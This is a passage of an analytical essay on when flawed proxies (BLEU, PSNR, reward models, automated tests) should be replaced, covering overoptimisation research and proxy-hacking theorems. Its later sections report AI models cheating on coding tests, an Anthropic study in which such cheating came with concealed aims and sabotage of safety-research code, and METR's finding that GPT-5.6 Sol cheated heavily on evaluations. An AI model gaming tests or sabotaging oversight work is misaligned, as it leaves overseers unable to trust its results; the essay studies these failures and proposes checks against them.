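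WMT, the annual conference on machine translation, grew out of workshops that began in the mid-2000s. The organisers of a 2005 competition between translation systems used BLEU to compare the entries. They added human judgements in 2006 and later based the official ranking on them. Philipp Koehn, one of the organisers, and Chris Callison-Burch, who joined him in running the competition, were both authors of the 2006 critique of BLEU.

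The organisers could set the rules for anyone who wanted to be ranked, and they asked the competing teams to help judge the translations. Volunteers contributed about 180 hours of work in 2006 and about 330 in 2007. The evaluation later relied partly on paid raters, and the organisers changed the rating method several times.

WMT, the best-known competition in machine translation, ranked systems by human judgement throughout the years in which nearly every translation paper reported BLEU. Its organisers had no authority over other papers. Developers continued to train their systems on cross-entropy, and most authors compared the results with BLEU, often on test sets that WMT had published.

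Automatic metrics have also regained some influence in the competition. In 2024 the organisers could not afford to have people judge every system, so they used newer automatic metrics to select which ones the raters would see. Human judgement still determined the official ranking of those systems. But if the metrics exclude a good system, the raters cannot correct the mistake. Microsoft took the same risk when it screened its models with BLEU.

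### Four conditions for replacement

These cases suggest four conditions that may make replacement easier:

| Condition | Weather forecasting | Netflix | WMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trainable alternative existed | Yes, diffusion and CRPS | Not needed to choose among finished files | Not needed to rank finished systems |
| People could check outcomes soon and cheaply | Yes, within days or against past weather | Partly, since viewing tests are slow but VMAF is quick | Soon, but not cheaply |
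| One body controlled the procedure | ECMWF controlled its own forecasts, but nobody controlled the field | Yes | Yes, within the competition |
| People could still report the old measure | Yes, RMSE | Yes, PSNR | Yes, BLEU |

Whether a replacement can be used for training seems to matter only when the proxy is a training loss. Netflix and WMT changed how they chose or ranked finished work, so they could use measures that would be hard for any algorithm to optimize step by step.

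A proxy is easier to replace when one body controls its use, but that control does not guarantee replacement. JVET sets the procedure for its video standards and still judges most small changes by PSNR, largely because viewing tests are too slow and imprecise for that purpose. Facebook had complete control of its news feed but could not quickly tell whether a ranking was good for its users. Central control is also not always necessary. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA adopted CRPS without being told to, and OpenAI could decide on its own to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified.

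Being able to report the old measure alongside the new one does not explain why some replacements succeeded and others failed, either. Translation researchers could always have reported a second metric beside BLEU, but most did not. In weather forecasting, the new loss quickly produced better forecasts by both the old measure and the new one, so developers had a reason to switch even if they cared only about the old measure.

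The ability to check a replacement quickly and with few resources may be the most important condition for replacing a training loss, but three cases cannot establish this. Four yes-or-no conditions allow 16 combinations, and these cases cover three at most. All three are successes chosen after the outcome was known, so they cannot show how often replacement fails when the same conditions hold. The comparison with JVET, Facebook and BLEU helps a little, but those examples were not a random sample either. A better test would start with a list of proposed replacements, including forgotten ones, and have researchers rate the conditions for each without knowing whether it succeeded.

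## When keeping a flawed proxy is reasonable and when it is dangerous

Many flawed proxies are not worth the trouble of replacing. An easily obtained proxy can lead to better decisions than an accurate measure that is hard to obtain, as long as people understand the proxy's errors, optimise it moderately, and keep comparing the results with the goal. Optimising the same proxy more strongly can do harm.

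### When a cheap measure beats an accurate one

Suppose a translation team has 100 versions of its system and wants to release the best. Human judges would rank them perfectly, but the team can afford to have only four versions judged. An automatic metric costs almost nothing to run on all 100, although its correlation with true quality is only 0.5. If quality and scores follow normal distributions, the team can expect these results:

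| Method | Quality of the chosen version, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| People judge four versions picked at random | 1.03 |
| The metric chooses from all 100 | 1.25 |
| The metric picks four, and people choose among those | 1.95 |

The mediocre metric does better than perfect judgement because it lets the team search 25 times as many versions. Combining the two works best and also protects the team if the metric is worse than they believed. If the metric were useless, the judges would be choosing among four random versions and would still reach 1.03.

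A flawed proxy is also safer to keep when its errors are known. Engineers know that PSNR penalises a slight shift of the picture far too heavily, so they can disregard the score in such cases. A newer measure may be more accurate on average but fail in cases nobody has checked, as COMET did when it gave credit to empty translations.

In this example, searching through more versions never hurts. With a million versions instead of 100, the one with the highest score would be 2.43 standard deviations above average in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that more searching never hurts when a metric's only fault is independent, normally distributed noise. The score then exaggerates how good the best versions are, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. Expected quality can fall as the score rises only if the metric has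 another kind of error.

### How a learned reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues studied such errors in reward models. Because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the "true" reward and label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimised a GPT-3 language model against the smaller models.

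The simplest method was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n replies and the small reward model picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the selected replies and the original model's replies. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true reward, counted from zero at the start, followed the curve

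R = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, it peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. The table compares this curve with one for a worse reward model.

| Replies to choose from | d | True reward, β = 0.1 | True reward, β = 0.2 |
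|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.16 |

These values of α and β are invented. Reaching the peak would take about 200 billion replies per prompt with β = 0.1, but about 1,400 with β = 0.2. The form of the curve has better support, because Gao and colleagues chose it from results with up to 1,000 replies and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

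With reinforcement learning, true reward R rose and fell in a similar way, following R = d(α − β ln d). This method moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a safe distance d for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for another. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at about the same d. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier.

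Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length when extra length no longer helps. Their experiment could not show the effect of mistakes in human judgement, because no humans took part. They mention an earlier case in which a robot hand trained on human approval learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

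Later studies found the same pattern in language models trained directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Correcting for reply length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

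Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. They conclude that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence, or d². Once K exceeds about log M, there is nothing more to gain. Doubling the data therefore raises the useful divergence by only ln 2, or about 0.7. For best-of-n, this means that twice as many comparisons justify choosing among roughly twice as many replies.

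In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and much smaller reward models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The predicted curve fitted the peak rewards closely, but for the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost as well.

Their theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. The proof uses an ideal reward model that estimates the true reward as well as the available comparisons allow, and maximising such an estimate never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models have systematic errors, which can cause further optimisation to lower the true reward.

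A system optimised past the peak may still be better than the one the developers started with. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves the term "reward hacking" for optimisation that leaves the true reward below that of the original system. On the curve with β = 0.1, a developer who stops at d = 8 has passed the peak but still has a gain of 1.6. Not optimising would have been better only if the developer had gone beyond d = 10.

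### Proxies that leave something out

A reward model tries to predict everything that people value in a reply, though it makes mistakes. Many other proxies omit part of the goal altogether, like a news feed's ranking score that has no term for users' well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about such proxies. A person values several attributes of the world, and a machine maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. They assume that:

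- more of any attribute makes the person better off, and more of any included attribute raises the proxy;
- all the attributes draw on limited resources, so that beyond some point the machine can increase one only by reducing another;
- the machine keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be, or rises without limit.

They add a condition called compactness, which requires that, for any level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a bounded set. Roughly, changing any attribute far enough must lead to a state that is infeasible or worse than that level. Under some further technical assumptions, this holds, for example, when further increases in an attribute matter less and less compared with what they take from the others.

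Under these conditions, the machine will eventually push true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The machine can always raise the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute a little more to increase an included one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness this outcome is not guaranteed for every proxy.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth illustrates the model with a world that contains only happiness x and beauty y. The world's value is x + y, and its resources allow any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The machine maximises happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure. The table shows what happens if the world starts at x = y = 2.

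| State | Happiness | Beauty | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Happiness maximised, beauty kept at 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Happiness maximised, beauty can fall to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Happiness maximised, beauty can fall to −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| Best possible state | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

The proxy is useful at first, since raising happiness from 2 to 4 uses spare resources without lowering beauty. But gaining the last quarter of a point of happiness lowers beauty by 2 points.

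Neth has two objections to the theorem. First, disaster follows from it only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and often it can't. If beauty cannot go below zero, for example, the machine still makes this world slightly better. Second, its compactness condition rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, although proxies plainly fail even when outcomes can only get so bad.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, "Actual Balance", which holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy completely must then make things worse, because it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. A world that starts with happiness and beauty both at 3 meets the condition, since its value would fall from 6 to 4.25, but a world that starts with both at 2 does not.

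A practical way to apply the condition to any proxy is to ask whether things would be worse than now if something the proxy ignores fell to its minimum. Neth gives the example of a university department that counts publications but not their significance. More papers may make up for slightly less significant ones, but no number of papers would help if none had any significance.

Neth also uses the model to show when a proxy is worth keeping, by comparing the cost of finding and maximising the true goal with the value lost by maximising the proxy, which is about 2.4 in the example. Starting from 2 of each, maximising happiness completely is the better choice if pursuing the true goal costs more than 2.4. Starting from 3 of each, maximising happiness completely is worse than doing nothing. These results all concern proxies that are maximised completely, so they don't show how soon the harm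 begins, which is usually what an engineer needs to know.

### Can any imperfect proxy be safe?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a stronger guarantee, that improving the proxy can never make the true result worse. It calls a proxy unhackable if the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies (ways of behaving) in opposite orders.

For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. The proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable, because it sometimes gives a better and a worse choice the same score but never ranks the worse one higher. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together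 are worth more to the owner.

Even the better proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clean the attic and kitchen 90% of the time, otherwise nothing | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although that policy is worth much less to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When every random policy is possible, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are close to the best does not remove this requirement. If the set of policies is finite, however, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

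This guarantee is too strict a test for everyday use. A proxy fails if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if no training process would move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The theorem does rule out designing a slightly simplified reward that is safe under unlimited optimisation. They therefore recommend limiting the optimisation or the available policies, and checking the system before using it.

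Even a small error in the reward can be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy is correct except that it gives a small reward for reaching a stepping stone to the real goal. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points but can be reached only once in 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 points per step. If waiting at the stepping stone earns 5 points per step, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there forever and never reach the goal. This single constructed example doesn't show that small errors are usually disastrous.

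### Whether people can stop in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for incomplete proxies. The first is for the machine to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that a suitable proxy rises only when true value does. In the example, keeping beauty at 2 brings the total to 6. The second is for people to keep updating the proxy so that it includes whatever currently matters most for the resources it uses. This works if the machine does not waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and lets people change its objective. Combining both leads to the best possible state, under extra assumptions about the shape of the value and resource functions.

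Neth replies that people use a proxy because they lack the information these remedies require. Holding beauty constant, for example, requires a way to measure it. A less demanding approach, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to stop optimizing the proxy when things start getting worse and then look for a better one. This doesn't guarantee the best result, but people need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell if the harm appears late or has several possible causes.

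Researchers disagree about whether such corrections usually come in time. Yohan John and colleagues (2024), in *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails*, argue that proxy failure is an inherent risk in any system that pursues goals, including brains, companies and evolving species. Selection or incentives based on an imperfect proxy create pressure that tends to make the proxy worse. But they also note that the failure is often only partial, because other forces limit it. For example, peahens may choose mates by their tails, but a tail that makes a peacock easy prey will not spread far, and a company whose managers chase a useless metric may lose its customers.

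In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how these limits could fail. He argues that machine learning makes it easier to achieve goals that people can measure, but helps much less with goals they can't. For instance, it may become easy to reduce reported crime without preventing crime. People would notice and correct the problems at first, but their corrections would also rely on measures, such as reported satisfaction, that powerful systems would learn to raise. A country that slowed down could fall behind its competitors. People would gradually lose the ability to steer society, without any single moment at which the proxies clearly failed.

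The outside limits that John and colleagues describe protect people only if they are independent of the proxy. Predation on peacocks doesn't depend on what peahens prefer, but a regulator who judges a company by its satisfaction survey depends on a number that the company can manipulate. Christiano's scenario is plausible, but he offers no evidence that it is happening. So far, some flawed proxies have been corrected quickly and others slowly. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because users could see the fault in the replies. Facebook took more than two years to remove all the weight from the "angry" reaction, whose effects on users were much harder to establish. The danger is therefore greatest where optimisation is strong and the harm is hard to see.

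### Rewards from automatic tests

Programming seems to be a favourable case, because a computer can check the work. Laboratories train coding models by giving them a task, running tests on their code, and rewarding solutions that pass. The test result is a proxy for the goal, which is a program that does what the user wants. Models can earn the reward without achieving that goal by exploiting gaps in the tests or in the system that runs them.

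Laboratories have good reasons to keep test-based rewards even though they know about the cheating. A test runs in seconds, and its result is the same each time and does not depend on how confidently the model describes its code. Engineers could not review millions of attempts by hand. A second model could judge the code automatically, but it would make errors that training could exploit. A laboratory that stopped using tests could also fall behind rivals that continued. If engineers notice one way of cheating, they can usually fix the tests that allow it and keep the rest.

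The incentive to cheat is strongest on hard tasks, which matter most for progress. If an exploit would pass the tests 90% of the time, cheating gains nothing on a task that the model can solve honestly in 95% of attempts, but it earns 18 times as much reward on a task that the model can solve in only 5%. If a broken test rejects every correct solution, only cheating earns reward, so training can reinforce it even if the model rarely tries it. If training tasks have faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro, some of those tasks teach models to cheat.

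Cheating might be acceptable if it produced nothing worse than some useless programs. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) suggests that it can do wider harm. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew could be cheated on. When the model began to cheat regularly, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests. For example, it was more willing to cooperate with malicious requests and more often concealed its aims. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

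Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it carried out longer tasks on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still learned to cheat, but the wider bad behaviour largely disappeared. The researchers' explanation is that, without this instruction, the model learns to associate cheating with being harmful in general.

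The researchers chose documents and tasks that made cheating more likely, so the study does not show how often ordinary training has these effects. It does show that developers cannot judge a flawed reward only by the tasks on which it is wrong. Because the remedy worked, developers may be able to prevent the worst effects without replacing the reward.

Cheating also damages the tests that people use to judge finished models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. R&D World gives the resulting estimates:

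| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out the cheating attempts discards data from some of the most informative tasks. The estimate that leaves them out has a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the highest figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

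Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for tasks it bypassed. Even the lowest estimate could be too high if some cheating went undetected. The results do not show that test-based rewards caused the cheating, because METR did not vary how the model was trained. The time horizon had worked reasonably well for models that cheated less, but it had become unusable for comparing this model with others.

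### Signs that a proxy is past its useful range

The most direct check is to measure the goal at several points during optimisation, using human judgement or another measure that is not part of the reward. If the proxy keeps rising while this measure levels off, it is time to stop. The exact peak is hard to find because the curve is nearly flat there, but this also means that stopping a little early loses little. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, stopping at 80% of the best distance loses only 4% of the possible gain.

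Developers should also compare the optimised system with the original, as well as with the previous version. Each of ten updates may look harmless compared with the version before it, even if together they have made the system worse than the original.

When direct measurement is too slow, there are earlier warnings:

- The system has moved far from its starting point without a matching increase in preference data. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests how the limit should grow, but the limit itself has to come from experiments with the reward model in question.
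- Separate proxies that used to agree now disagree about the highest-scoring outputs. Agreement is weaker evidence of safety, because, as Neth points out, a whole set of proxies can omit the same thing.
- Something the proxy leaves out is getting worse. A team can list such things in advance, such as the readability of code or the diversity of a news feed, and inspect them on a small sample.
- A reasonable change in the scoring rule greatly changes the result, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

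For test-based rewards, engineers can read a random sample of the solutions that passed. If 2% of these cheat, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one cheat, though reviewers still have to recognise it. A high rate of cheating on the hardest tasks is a particularly bad sign, since success on those tasks raises a model's score the most. Anthropic's study also gives engineers a reason to test for bad behaviour outside programming whenever cheating becomes common.

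These checks work only while they stay separate from the optimisation. If developers add a cheating detector to the reward, the model can learn either to stop cheating or to avoid detection, and developers cannot tell which from the detector alone. The A/B test of GPT-4o had a similar weakness. Developers therefore need at least one check that they never train on.

Outside evaluators can provide such a check, but their independence may be limited too. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, which can help reveal cheating. Because the information was sensitive, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR still published the finding about cheating, but readers cannot tell whether the review changed anything else.
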